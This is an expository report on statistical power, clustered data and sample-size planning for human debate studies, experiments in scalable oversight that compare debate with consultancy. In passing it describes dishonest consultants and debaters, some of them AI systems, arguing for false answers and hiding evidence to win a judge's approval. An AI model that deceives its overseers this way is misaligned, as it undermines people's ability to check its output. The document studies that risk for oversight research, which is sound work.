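# Statistical power and clustered data in debate studies with few human judges

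## What a human debate study measures and what its data look like

A human debate study is an experiment in which people judge which of two answers to a question is correct after reading arguments from better-informed experts, who can be other people or AI systems. Researchers vary the protocol, meaning the procedure for informing judges before they decide, and compare how often judges pick the right answer under each one. Many of these studies rely on a few dozen judges, who each decide many questions, often the same ones as other judges. Several hundred decisions can therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent decisions would.

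Interest in such experiments comes from AI safety. Companies train AI systems partly on human ratings of their output, which works only as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this problem, known as scalable oversight, as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to do this. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a human picks the winner. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the side with the true answer should have an advantage.

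Only an experiment can settle whether it has that edge with real people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) name human cognitive biases as an important reason for doubt, since people tend to favour whatever supports what they already believe. The experiment can't use questions that no human can answer, because nobody could score the judges. As a stand-in, researchers use questions with known answers and make sure that the experts know something the judge doesn't.

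### One question under two protocols

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with reading comprehension. They took questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, kept hard ones about old science-fiction stories, and cut the four answer options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The experts read the whole story. The judge saw only the experts' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim.

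One question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. A is correct, though someone who knows the Cold War but not the story could easily lean towards B.

In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and the debaters take turns. A speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. On every turn the judge gives a probability for each answer and either ends the session or pays a small penalty to continue. In the Pashkov debate, the judge began at 50% and moved to 70% for B after the opening statements. The debater for B had quoted Pashkov as favouring "any disturbance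 close to the United States". The debater for A later quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The debater for B never contested it, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

In a consultancy, one expert argues for a single assigned answer and the judge questions that expert. The assigned answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The consultant gets twice as much space as a single debater, so the amount of argument per round is the same as in a debate. On the Pashkov question, the consultant was assigned B. The consultant kept returning to the same line about a disturbance near the United States, and mentioned the Cubans' arrest only when the judge demanded evidence for the other side. After eleven speeches, the judge chose B, the wrong answer, with 60% confidence and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

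Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand as an illustration, so the pair is not evidence that debate works. The difference may have come from the protocol, a less sharp consultancy judge, or an unusually good consultant.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy, the comparison for debate, as a worst case of current training methods, in which an expert who wants approval argues just as hard for false answers as for true ones. A judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that this setup doesn't capture the worry that people who know a system is usually right will defer to it when it is wrong. Beating consultancy is a real test, but it doesn't show that debate beats simply trusting a mostly accurate model.

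Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but replaced the human experts with language models. They also added "static" versions, in which the judge reads a finished transcript without asking questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI debaters argue about scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know about, without hiding any text.

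### One row per verdict

Despite these differences, the data from any such study fit the same kind of table. Each row records one verdict, which is one judge's final choice of answer on one question under one protocol, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Here are a few rows from an invented study with 200 verdicts.

| Row | Judge | Question | Story | Transcript | Protocol | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
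| 1 | J01 | Q01 | S01 | T001 | Debate | 1 |
| 2 | J01 | Q07 | S04 | T002 | Consultancy | 0 |
| 3 | J01 | Q12 | S06 | T003 | Debate | 1 |
| 4 | J02 | Q01 | S01 | T001 | Debate | 1 |
| 5 | J02 | Q08 | S04 | T004 | Consultancy | 1 |
| 6 | J03 | Q01 | S01 | T005 | Consultancy | 0 |
| 7 | J03 | Q07 | S04 | T006 | Debate | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 200 | J20 | Q40 | S20 | T160 | Consultancy | 1 |

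The 200 rows record ten verdicts from each of 20 judges. Each of the 40 questions went to five judges, and each of the 20 stories supplied two questions. Rows 1, 2 and 3 share a judge, and if J01 is a careful reader, all three are more likely to be correct. Rows 1, 4 and 6 share a question, which may be easy. Rows 2 and 5 have different questions but the same story, and a confusing plot could make both less likely to be correct. Rows 1 and 4 also share a transcript, so if the honest debater forgot the decisive quotation, both judges were less likely to answer correctly.

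Verdicts that come from the same judge or concern the same question tend to agree, and each such group is called a cluster. The clusters overlap because each judge sees many questions and each question has several judges. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

Some of this sharing is a design choice. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every verdict, so no two judges read the same debate. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story, partly so that an expert who had read a long story could argue about it more than once. They also ran some questions several times. Anyone who wants to reanalyse a study needs all the identifying columns, because a file with only the protocol and the score doesn't show which rows belong together.

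### From the table to a p-value

The accuracy gap is the percentage of debates that judges get right minus the percentage of consultancies they get right. Suppose 100 of the 200 verdicts came from debates and 100 from consultancies, and the judges got 80 of the debates and 70 of the consultancies right. The gap is then 10 percentage points, the same gap Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 (84% for debate and 74% for consultancy).

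A second batch of 200 verdicts would probably give a somewhat different gap, say 4 points or 15. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance in sampling produces. For independent verdicts the formula is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares correct under the two protocols and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of verdicts. With the invented figures this gives √(0.0016 + 0.0021) ≈ 0.061, or about 6.1 percentage points (own arithmetic, as are the other results for this example).

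A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −2 to +22 points. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes both zero and a gap of 20 points, which would be very large.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two protocols were equally accurate. In the example, it is about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. The p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no true difference, so it can't also give the probability of that assumption, and a p-value of 0.10 does not mean that the result has a 10% chance of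 being noise.

Studies with nearly the same accuracy gap can also have very different p-values. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of human judges and claims about COVID-19, reports 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, with p < 0.01. The gap is practically the same as in the invented study, but the p-value is at least ten times smaller. The p-values differ because of the standard error, which depends on the number of verdicts and on how the analyst treats the links between them.

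Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. If debate raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a study with 100 independent verdicts per protocol would have a power of a little under 40%, so most teams that ran it would report no significant difference. A team would have to observe a gap of about 12 points to reach significance, so every significant result in favour of debate would overstate the true gap of 10 points.

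Researchers can estimate a study's power before recruiting anyone. Recchia and colleagues did this for an experiment with 192 participants. Their analysis suggested 85% power to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) on their key test, which compared people who had consulted a language model with the model alone. If the true effect was that size and the calculation's assumptions held, about 15 in 100 such experiments would still miss it.

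All the calculations for the invented study treated the 200 verdicts as independent, like coin tosses, but the table shows that they aren't. Clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) by a factor called the design effect, so the standard error of 6.1 points may be too small, the interval too narrow, and the p-value too low.

### Why human verdicts are scarce

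The obvious remedy is to collect more data from more people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive in AI training generally. Debate studies add some other difficulties.

The main constraint is that judges must not already know the story, because if they do, their accuracy is little evidence about the protocol. Old and obscure fiction solves this quite well. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. But a judge who has sat through one debate about "The Cool War" knows who Pashkov is and roughly what he did, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Participants also took turns as debaters, and anyone who had read a story in order to argue about it could not judge it.

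Khan and colleagues faced the same limit because they had few usable questions. They wanted hard questions with clear answers, and no judge could see the same story twice. That left 200 questions for all their human experiments, of which they set aside 47 for the main test. Studies with AI judges don't have this shortage, since a language model can start afresh on the same question each time.

Sessions are also slow. In the 2023 study, the experts had to read stories averaging 27,700 characters, and a human consultancy took four rounds on average. Collection ran from February to August and produced 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants across four conditions. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Using AI experts removes part of this labour, but humans still have to do the judging. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of annotator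 time at $35 an hour, or at least $35,000 in wages (own arithmetic).

A study can recruit hundreds of people and ask each for one verdict. Carro and colleagues did roughly this with 507 judges across five experiments, each of whom read one debate or took part in one consultancy. They kept the debates short, with three turns per debater and a limit of 100 words a turn. But judges used this way have no practice. Khan and colleagues put 30 recruits through a week of training and a week of filtering, then had the 21 who remained complete an exercise in giving well-calibrated probabilities. After that much preparation, a team will naturally want dozens of verdicts from each person, so when researchers care about skilled judging, we should expect a small group of judges who each give many verdicts.

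### Two questions to ask of any result

The first thing to check in a debate study is how many independent sources of information its result rests on. The main test of Khan and colleagues has 953 verdicts, but these come from 21 judges and 47 questions, or about 45 verdicts per judge and 20 per question (own arithmetic). The number of judges matters most if judges differ a lot in how much debate helps them, and the number of questions matters most if the questions differ more. The study by Carro and colleagues looks much stronger in this respect, with 507 judges and no repeats. However, it covers just 10 general topics, each split into 10 subtopics, and a stubborn public misconception about one topic could push many verdicts in the same direction, so the study may have fewer than 507 independent sources of information.

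The standard error also depends on which new judges and new questions the result is meant to apply to. If the researchers claim only that similar judges would do better with debate on these same 47 questions, the luck involved in picking the questions is irrelevant, because the questions stay the same. If they claim that debate helps with hard reading-comprehension questions in general, the 47 are a sample, and the standard error has to allow for the different gap that another 47 might have given. The same reasoning applies to judges. People who care about AI oversight nearly always want the broader claim, because they want to supervise AI systems on new questions whose answers aren't already known.

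Statistics can support that step only for questions and judges like those the researchers sampled. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might behave differently on harder questions, large bodies of scientific knowledge or ideologically charged issues. A very small standard error on questions about science-fiction stories would not show how debate performs in those cases.

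## How shared judges and questions reduce the information in the data

When two verdicts share a judge or a question, the second partly repeats what researchers learned from the first. The more strongly that judge or question affects verdicts, the more the second repeats. For the accuracy gap between protocols, it also matters whether the judge or question affects verdicts equally under both.

### What makes verdicts agree

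The most obvious source of agreement is the judge's skill, which affects every verdict that judge gives. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges together decided 36 human debates and got them all right, and every judge in the better half scored at least 90%, against an average of 84%. Some of this spread is luck. If those two had 18 debates each, a judge of average skill would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record (own arithmetic), so with up to 19 judges, one perfect record would not be very surprising. Two perfect records suggest that skill did vary, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

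Shared questions, stories and transcripts also make verdicts more alike, as the table for the invented study showed. So do debaters who take part in many sessions. In the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies that Michael and colleagues collected, 19 people filled 404 expert roles, or about 21 each (own arithmetic). A persuasive debater affects the verdicts of many judges, helping them when arguing for the true answer and misleading them when arguing for the false one. With AI debaters, one model may argue in every session, in which case the data can't show how much the results would change with another model.

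Conferring between judges is harder to spot because the data file doesn't record it. Two judges who settle on an answer together have given only one independent verdict. Discussion after a debate can matter too. Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each session and held feedback sessions, and they noticed that judges came to rule strongly against debaters caught in an obvious lie. If judges pick up a habit like this from one another, it shifts all their verdicts together, and comparing those judges with each other won't reveal it.

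In a footnote, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests treat the debates as independent, which isn't strictly true. Debates shared stories and repeated questions, and each condition had a different mix of participants.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance in verdicts that comes from differences between clusters. It is also the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. If ρ is 0 for judges, knowing that a judge got one question right doesn't help predict whether that judge's next verdict will be right, and if ρ is 1, each judge is always right or always wrong.

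Suppose a judge gives m verdicts, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum has two parts. The verdicts' own variances contribute mσ². Each verdict also varies together with the m − 1 others, which contributes m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the judge's average score:

Var(average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of this variance to the σ²/m that independent verdicts would give. Averaging over several judges with m verdicts each reduces the variance but doesn't change the factor. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on the extra variance that arises when survey-takers sample people in groups.

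In the invented study, 20 judges gave ten verdicts each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. If ρ is 0.10, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective number falls to about 105 (own arithmetic, as are all later figures for invented studies). Neither correlation is extreme. If average accuracy is around 75%, they imply that judges' true accuracies have standard deviations of roughly 10 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

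Each extra verdict from the same judge adds less information. With 20 judges and ρ at 0.10, doubling the load from ten verdicts each to 20 raises the effective number of verdicts only from 105 to 138. Recruiting another 20 judges for ten verdicts each would add just as many verdicts and raise the effective number to 211. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's preferences between AI outputs, derives the number of correlated judgments needed to match a given number of independent ones, which grows without limit as the target approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.10, one judge's verdicts can therefore never be worth more than ten independent verdicts, and the verdicts of 20 judges can never be worth more than 200.

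Real studies rarely have clusters of equal size. Kish's approximation uses the average cluster size for m, which works well if the sizes are similar but understates the design effect when a few judges give most of the verdicts. If ten of the 20 judges gave 15 verdicts each and the other ten gave five each, the average would still be ten, but the design effect at ρ = 0.10 would be 2.15 instead of 1.9.

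Researchers can't determine ρ from a study's design, and it can differ enormously between datasets that look alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for AI models on two reading-comprehension tests with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 percentage points on RACE-H, but tripled it from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a design effect of about 9 (own arithmetic). These figures come from models answering questions themselves, so they can't be applied to human judges of debates, but they show that shared passages can greatly increase the standard error.

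### Judges who see one protocol and judges who see both

The calculation so far is for average accuracy. For the accuracy gap, the effect of sharing judges depends on how the researchers assign them.

Suppose ten of the 20 judges see only debates and the other ten see only consultancies. If the debate group has the better judges, debate will look better than it is. Differences in skill between the two groups therefore add to the error in the estimated gap, and the design effect applies in full. The standard error of 6.1 points calculated earlier for independent verdicts rises to 7.3 points if ρ is 0.05 and to 8.4 points if ρ is 0.10. With ρ at 0.10, the 95% interval around a gap of 10 points runs from about −6 to +26.

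Now suppose that every judge decides five debates and five consultancies. One judge's true accuracy is 90% with debate and 80% with consultancy, while another's is 70% and 60%. They differ in skill by 20 points, but debate helps each of them by 10. Subtracting each judge's consultancy score from their debate score removes the difference in skill.

Subtraction can't remove variation in the effect itself. If debate raised one judge's accuracy by 30 points and lowered another's by 10, the average would be a gain of 10 points, but it would depend heavily on which judges the researchers recruited. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain this distinction for psychology experiments in general. When participants experience both conditions, differences in their average responses don't add to the standard error of the comparison, but it does increase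 with differences in how they respond to the conditions, which analysts model with random slopes.

The design effect formula also works when judges see both protocols, but ρ must then describe the paired differences rather than the raw verdicts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on feedback about computer code, applies the formula this way, so ρ is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between clusters. Using the correlation between raw verdicts would be a mistake because it includes judge skill, which cancels when the differences are taken. In the invented study, each judge's five debates and five consultancies can form five pairs, for 100 pairs in all. If the differences from one judge have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.2 and the study has about 83 effective pairs.

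Judd and colleagues recommend exposing participants to both conditions when feasible, but they warn about order effects, carry-over and participants guessing the purpose of the study. Carry-over is a serious possibility in debate studies because someone who has just watched a debater expose a lie may question the next consultant much harder. That would raise accuracy in consultancy and shrink the gap between consultancy and debate. Randomizing the order spreads this influence between the protocols but does not remove it.

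### When ignoring the pairing is too cautious

Ignoring clustering can make the standard error too small or, in a study where judges see both protocols, too large.

Miller explains why pairing reduces variance when AI models answer the same questions, and the same algebra applies to judges. The variance of a difference between two averages is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If people who do well with debate also tend to do well with consultancy, the covariance is positive, and a test that treats the two sets of verdicts as unrelated overstates the variance because it omits the subtraction. In Miller's example, where scores vary only between questions and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference (this report's calculation; Miller gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't follow from his variances and covariance).

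But an analyst who ignores the judges also misses the variation in how much debate helps them, which makes the standard error too small. With five verdicts per protocol from each judge, the two mistakes roughly cancel when the standard deviation of judges' true accuracy is 1.5 times that of the benefit of debate, for example 15 points and 10 points. The simple test is too confident if the benefit varies more than this and too cautious if it varies less.

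The simple test is more likely to understate uncertainty when each judge gives more verdicts. With 20 verdicts per protocol from each judge and the same variation in skill, it does so once the benefit of debate varies between judges by more than about 5 points. Simple tests are therefore risky in studies with few judges who each give many verdicts, even if every judge saw both protocols.

### The same reasoning for questions

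Differences in question difficulty can affect the gap between protocols just as differences in judge skill can. Suppose the invented study used 20 of its 40 questions only for debates and the other 20 only for consultancies. If true accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance differences in difficulty between the two sets would alone give the gap a standard error of 4.7 points. Using every question equally often under both protocols removes this component. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in how much debate helps on each question.

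A judge can't decide the same question twice, so different judges have to see it under the two protocols. Judd and colleagues call this a counterbalanced design. With 20 judges and ten questions, it could look like this:

| | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1–10 | Debate | Consultancy |
| Judges 11–20 | Consultancy | Debate |

Each judge gives ten verdicts, five under each protocol, and each question receives ten verdicts under each protocol. Judges' general skill and questions' general difficulty therefore cancel when the two protocols are compared.

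The benefit of debate probably varies between questions. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies judges got wrong, the judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater can supply that evidence, so debate should help most on questions where evidence is easy to hide. In 13% of the debates judges got wrong, the question had a false premise or the official answer was plainly mistaken. A second debater is unlikely to help much with such questions.

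### The variance of the accuracy gap

For a balanced crossed design, the contributions of judges, questions and single verdicts add up:

Var(gap) = V_J/J + V_Q/Q + 4V_R/N

J, Q and N are the numbers of judges, questions and verdicts. V_J and V_Q are the variances in the protocol's true effect between judges and between questions. V_R is the residual variance in single verdicts after accounting for these effects, judges' general skill and questions' general difficulty. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum. Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula, but they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their variances for the effect are a quarter of V_J and V_Q.

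The judge term shrinks only when researchers recruit more judges, because extra verdicts from the same judges don't average out differences in how individual judges respond to debate. The question term shrinks only with more questions. The residual term covers everything specific to one verdict, such as a lapse of attention or a judge who knows about the Cold War getting a question about a Russian agent. This term contains a 4 because each protocol gets half of the verdicts, so its average has a residual variance of V_R/(N/2), or 2V_R/N. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, which gives 4V_R/N.

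Suppose the effect of debate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between judges and 15 between questions. On the 0-to-1 scale, V_J is then 0.01 and V_Q is 0.0225. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the total variance of a verdict is about 0.185, and a residual variance of 0.15 is plausible. These values are assumed in order to show how the formula behaves, because no debate study cited here reports such estimates.

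| Verdicts | Judges | Questions | Judge term | Question term | Residual term | Standard error | If all verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 0.00050 | 0.00045 | 0.00300 | 6.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 0.00050 | 0.00225 | 0.00300 | 7.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 0.00050 | 0.00045 | 0.00060 | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |

With 200 verdicts spread over 50 questions, most of the variance is residual, and the simple calculation is nearly right. With 1,000 verdicts from the same 20 judges on the same 50 questions, the simple standard error is about 30% too small. The judge and question terms alone would give a standard error of 3.1 points, so more verdicts could not bring it below that, and no more are available because each judge has already seen every question.

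Judd and colleagues point out that if a study has only a few questions, adding judges raises its power towards a limit that may be well below 100%. They suggest splitting judges into groups that each get their own set of questions, so that the study covers more questions without giving any judge more work. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found a similar advantage when people rated computer-written summaries. For the same number of ratings, giving each rater separate documents reproduced the full study's results at least as well as having raters share documents, and usually better.

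Debate studies can't fully follow that advice. A question that only one judge sees can appear under only one protocol, so its difficulty no longer cancels out when the protocols are compared. Giving each question to two judges, one under each protocol, lets its difficulty cancel out and still covers as many questions as possible. Researchers can use a sample-size calculation to check whether the gain in precision is worth the work of finding more questions and having experts read more stories.

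The formula also makes strong assumptions. Each judge's verdicts must be split equally between the protocols, and so must the verdicts on each question. The judges and questions must be independent samples from the populations of interest. Verdicts must be unrelated except through a shared judge or question, so judges can't confer or learn much as they go. If questions share a story, the formula needs another term for how much the effect varies between stories. Reused transcripts also need their own term, because each transcript belongs to only one protocol and its quality therefore doesn't cancel when the protocols are compared.

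The residual variance of right-or-wrong scores depends on accuracy. It is 0.25 for a judge at 50% and 0.09 for one at 90%. A judge who already gets 95% of consultancies right also can't gain 10 points from debate, so differences in skill produce differences in the effect even if debate improves everyone's reasoning by the same amount. The formula is therefore an approximation for right-or-wrong scores, and it is least reliable when some judges or questions are near 100%.

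### Are the questions fixed or a sample?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether V_Q/Q belongs in the formula. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing whether a result was likely to hold for new participants, then writing as if it also held for new words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because their analysis treated the words as fixed, meaning that a repeat of the experiment would use the same ones. Wolsiefer and colleagues make the same criticism of research on implicit attitudes. Results from an analysis that treats items as fixed can extend to other people only if those people see the same items.

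A test that allows for variation between judges or between questions, but not both, can produce far too many false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which participants and items played these roles. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. With the usual 5% threshold, that would mean a significant result in at least half of all experiments with no real effect.

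However, in the same simulations, the tests that allowed for both kinds of variation were very conservative when the items varied little or the treatment affected participants in much the same way. Researchers who use these tests can therefore miss real effects. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many people had misunderstood Clark. If researchers match their items or counterbalance them across conditions, differences between items no longer distort the comparison, and a separate analysis by item is unnecessary.

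That argument holds if debate helps about equally on every question. Counterbalancing removes the effect of general difficulty, and V_Q is close to zero, so researchers can safely treat the questions as fixed. If the benefit varies between questions, the V_Q/Q term remains in the variance however carefully they counterbalance. The argument then holds only if they want to draw conclusions about just the questions they used.

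In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny revived Clark's criticism for a wider audience. They showed that ignoring variation in either participants or items can seriously bias a test, and they proposed mixed-effects models that account for both at once. Before such models were common, researchers often ran one analysis by participant and another by item. The two analyses were awkward to combine, which may partly explain why decades of warnings had so little effect.

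A more basic objection is that nobody draws debate questions at random from all the questions that matter. Michael and colleagues took theirs from old science-fiction stories and filtered them for difficulty. Miller treats test questions as draws from a "super-population" that he describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and a sceptic could say that a standard error has no real meaning when the population is imaginary. On this view, it is more honest to report the results on the questions used and leave any wider conclusion to judgment.

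The objection is right that no standard error can cover the step from science fiction to other fields. But leaving out the question term doesn't narrow the claim if readers still treat the result as evidence about debate in general. Even the narrower claim that debate would help on other hard questions about similar stories needs that term. Researchers should therefore treat questions as a sample by default, and those who treat them as fixed should limit their conclusions to the questions they studied.

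Whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample can decide whether a result is significant. In the invented study with 200 verdicts and ten questions, treating the questions as fixed removes the question term and lowers the standard error from 7.6 to 5.9 points. A gap of 12 points would then have a p-value of about 0.04, compared with about 0.11 when the questions are treated as a sample. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies only to those ten questions, so a claim about similar questions needs the second.

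For years, psychologists studied the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. According to Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, that literature relied almost entirely on a single sample of items, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiments with new people and the same items couldn't have exposed the problem. Westfall and colleagues recommend that replications use new items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original. For a debate study, this means finding new stories and questions, even though reusing the old ones would be much cheaper.

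## How many judges and questions are needed

To calculate a sample size, researchers have to choose the smallest accuracy gap they want to detect. They also have to guess how accurate judges will be under each protocol and how much verdicts will vary between judges and between questions. Nobody has the data for those guesses before the study starts, so careful researchers try several values.

Many researchers choose a sample size without calculating power. *Power to Detect What?*, a paper on social and personality psychology, lists intuition and rules of thumb, such as 20 observations per condition, as the usual methods. If the true accuracies were 75% with consultancy and 85% with debate, 20 independent verdicts per protocol would produce a significant result in about one study in eight. This figure, like every sample size and power figure below that has no source, was calculated for this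 report. Intuition is unreliable too. According to *Researchers’ Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, 89% of 214 respondents overestimated the power of designs with a small expected effect, and 95% underestimated the sample size needed.

### Which gap is worth detecting

The smallest gap of interest is the smallest difference in accuracy that would change a decision, such as whether to use debate instead of consultancy. It depends on how much debate costs. Debate needs two people to argue where consultancy needs one, and each has to read a long story first, so a gain of 5 points may not be worth the expense. If AI systems supply the arguments, a second debater costs very little, and 5 points could easily justify using debate.

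The starting accuracy matters too. An increase from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the wrong verdicts, while an increase from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. A team should therefore state both accuracies, not just the gap between them.

The smallest difference a study should be able to detect is a partly arbitrary choice, but a team that doesn't make it still sets that number indirectly, because its budget limits the size of the study. Miller rearranges the sample-size formula to give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with a given power. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it is 2.8 times the standard error. A study with a standard error of 5 points can therefore reliably detect only gaps of 14 points or more.

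The smallest gap of interest also helps with interpreting a null result. If the smallest gap a team cares about is 5 points, a non-significant result is evidence against adopting debate only if the confidence interval excludes gaps that large. With a standard error of 5 points, the interval extends almost 10 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimated gap of zero would leave a true gap of 5 points quite possible.

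### Why a pilot's gap is a poor planning value

A small pilot estimates the gap between protocols too imprecisely to be used for choosing the sample size. Suppose the true accuracies are 75% under consultancy and 85% under debate, and a pilot collects 20 independent verdicts under each. The standard error of the measured gap is about 12.5 points, so most pilots of this size would give results anywhere between a 15-point advantage for consultancy and a 35-point advantage for debate.

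About one pilot in five would show a gap of 20 points or more. A team that saw 70% under one protocol and 90% under the other, and planned for that difference, would collect 59 verdicts per protocol. It would then have 28% power to detect the true 10-point gap. A team whose pilot showed no gap might drop the project, so the studies that go ahead would tend to be those whose pilots overstated the gap and whose samples are therefore too small.

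*How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter, simulates groups whose true means differ by 0.3 standard deviations or not at all. With 10 or 20 people per group, the observed means vary so much that the two cases overlap considerably. The means are more stable with 80 or more people per group.

A gap from an earlier published study has the same weakness, and if the study attracted attention because its result was significant, the gap is probably also too large. Anderson and colleagues (2017) show that planning around an earlier study's effect often leads to underpowered studies, "sometimes to an alarming degree". They propose first adjusting the estimate for bias and uncertainty, and provide software that does this. Planning around the 10-point gap that Michael and colleagues found in 2023 is therefore risky, unless a team would choose 10 points anyway.

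Pilots are still useful for finding out how long sessions take, how many judges drop out, which questions are confusing and roughly how accurate people are. They provide little information about how much judges differ. Even if a pilot measured the benefit of debate perfectly for each of five judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the pilot's estimate.

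### Sample sizes for independent verdicts

If every verdict were independent, the number needed under each protocol would be

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, because an estimate has to lie that many standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance threshold for 80% of estimates to clear it. The squared sum is about 7.85.

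The last two columns of this table show the result multiplied by the design effects calculated earlier for intraclass correlations of 0.05 and 0.10. Those design effects assume that each judge gives ten verdicts, all under one protocol.

| Consultancy | Debate | Gap | Verdicts per protocol if independent | With a design effect of 1.45 | With a design effect of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 15 points | 118 | 171 | 224 |
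| 75% | 85% | 10 points | 248 | 359 | 470 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 points | 291 | 422 | 552 |
| 80% | 85% | 5 points | 903 | 1,309 | 1,715 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed. A study also needs more verdicts when accuracies are closer to 50%, because individual verdicts are less predictable. With ten verdicts per judge and a design effect of 1.9, a study would need 172 judges under each protocol to detect a 5-point gap.

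Multiplying by the design effect works only if the extra verdicts come from new judges, because more verdicts from the same judges raise the design effect. At a correlation of 0.10, each judge counts for at most ten independent verdicts, so a study with ten judges per protocol is limited to the equivalent of 100 and could never reach the 118 in the top row.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library for comparing AI models. One of its functions calculates either the number of test items needed to detect a given gap or the power that a given number of items provides. By default, it uses a two-proportion approximation like the one above. A simulation option lets users set the fraction of items on which shared difficulty links the two models' results. Chandrahas calls this setting simplified and says users should treat its results as indicative. The setting doesn't represent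 judges who each give many verdicts, so for a debate study the result is only a starting point.

### The ceiling that few judges and questions impose

For a study in which every judge sees both protocols, the variance formula from the previous section is more useful than a single design effect. Suppose a team has 20 judges, 60 questions and 400 verdicts, with a residual variance of 0.16. As before, assume that the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 10 points between judges and 15 between questions. Then

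SE = √(0.01/20 + 0.0225/60 + 4 × 0.16/400) = √(0.0005 + 0.000375 + 0.0016) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 points. The power to detect a 10-point gap is 52%, little better than a coin toss. Treating the 400 verdicts as independent, with accuracies of 75% and 85%, would have suggested 71%.

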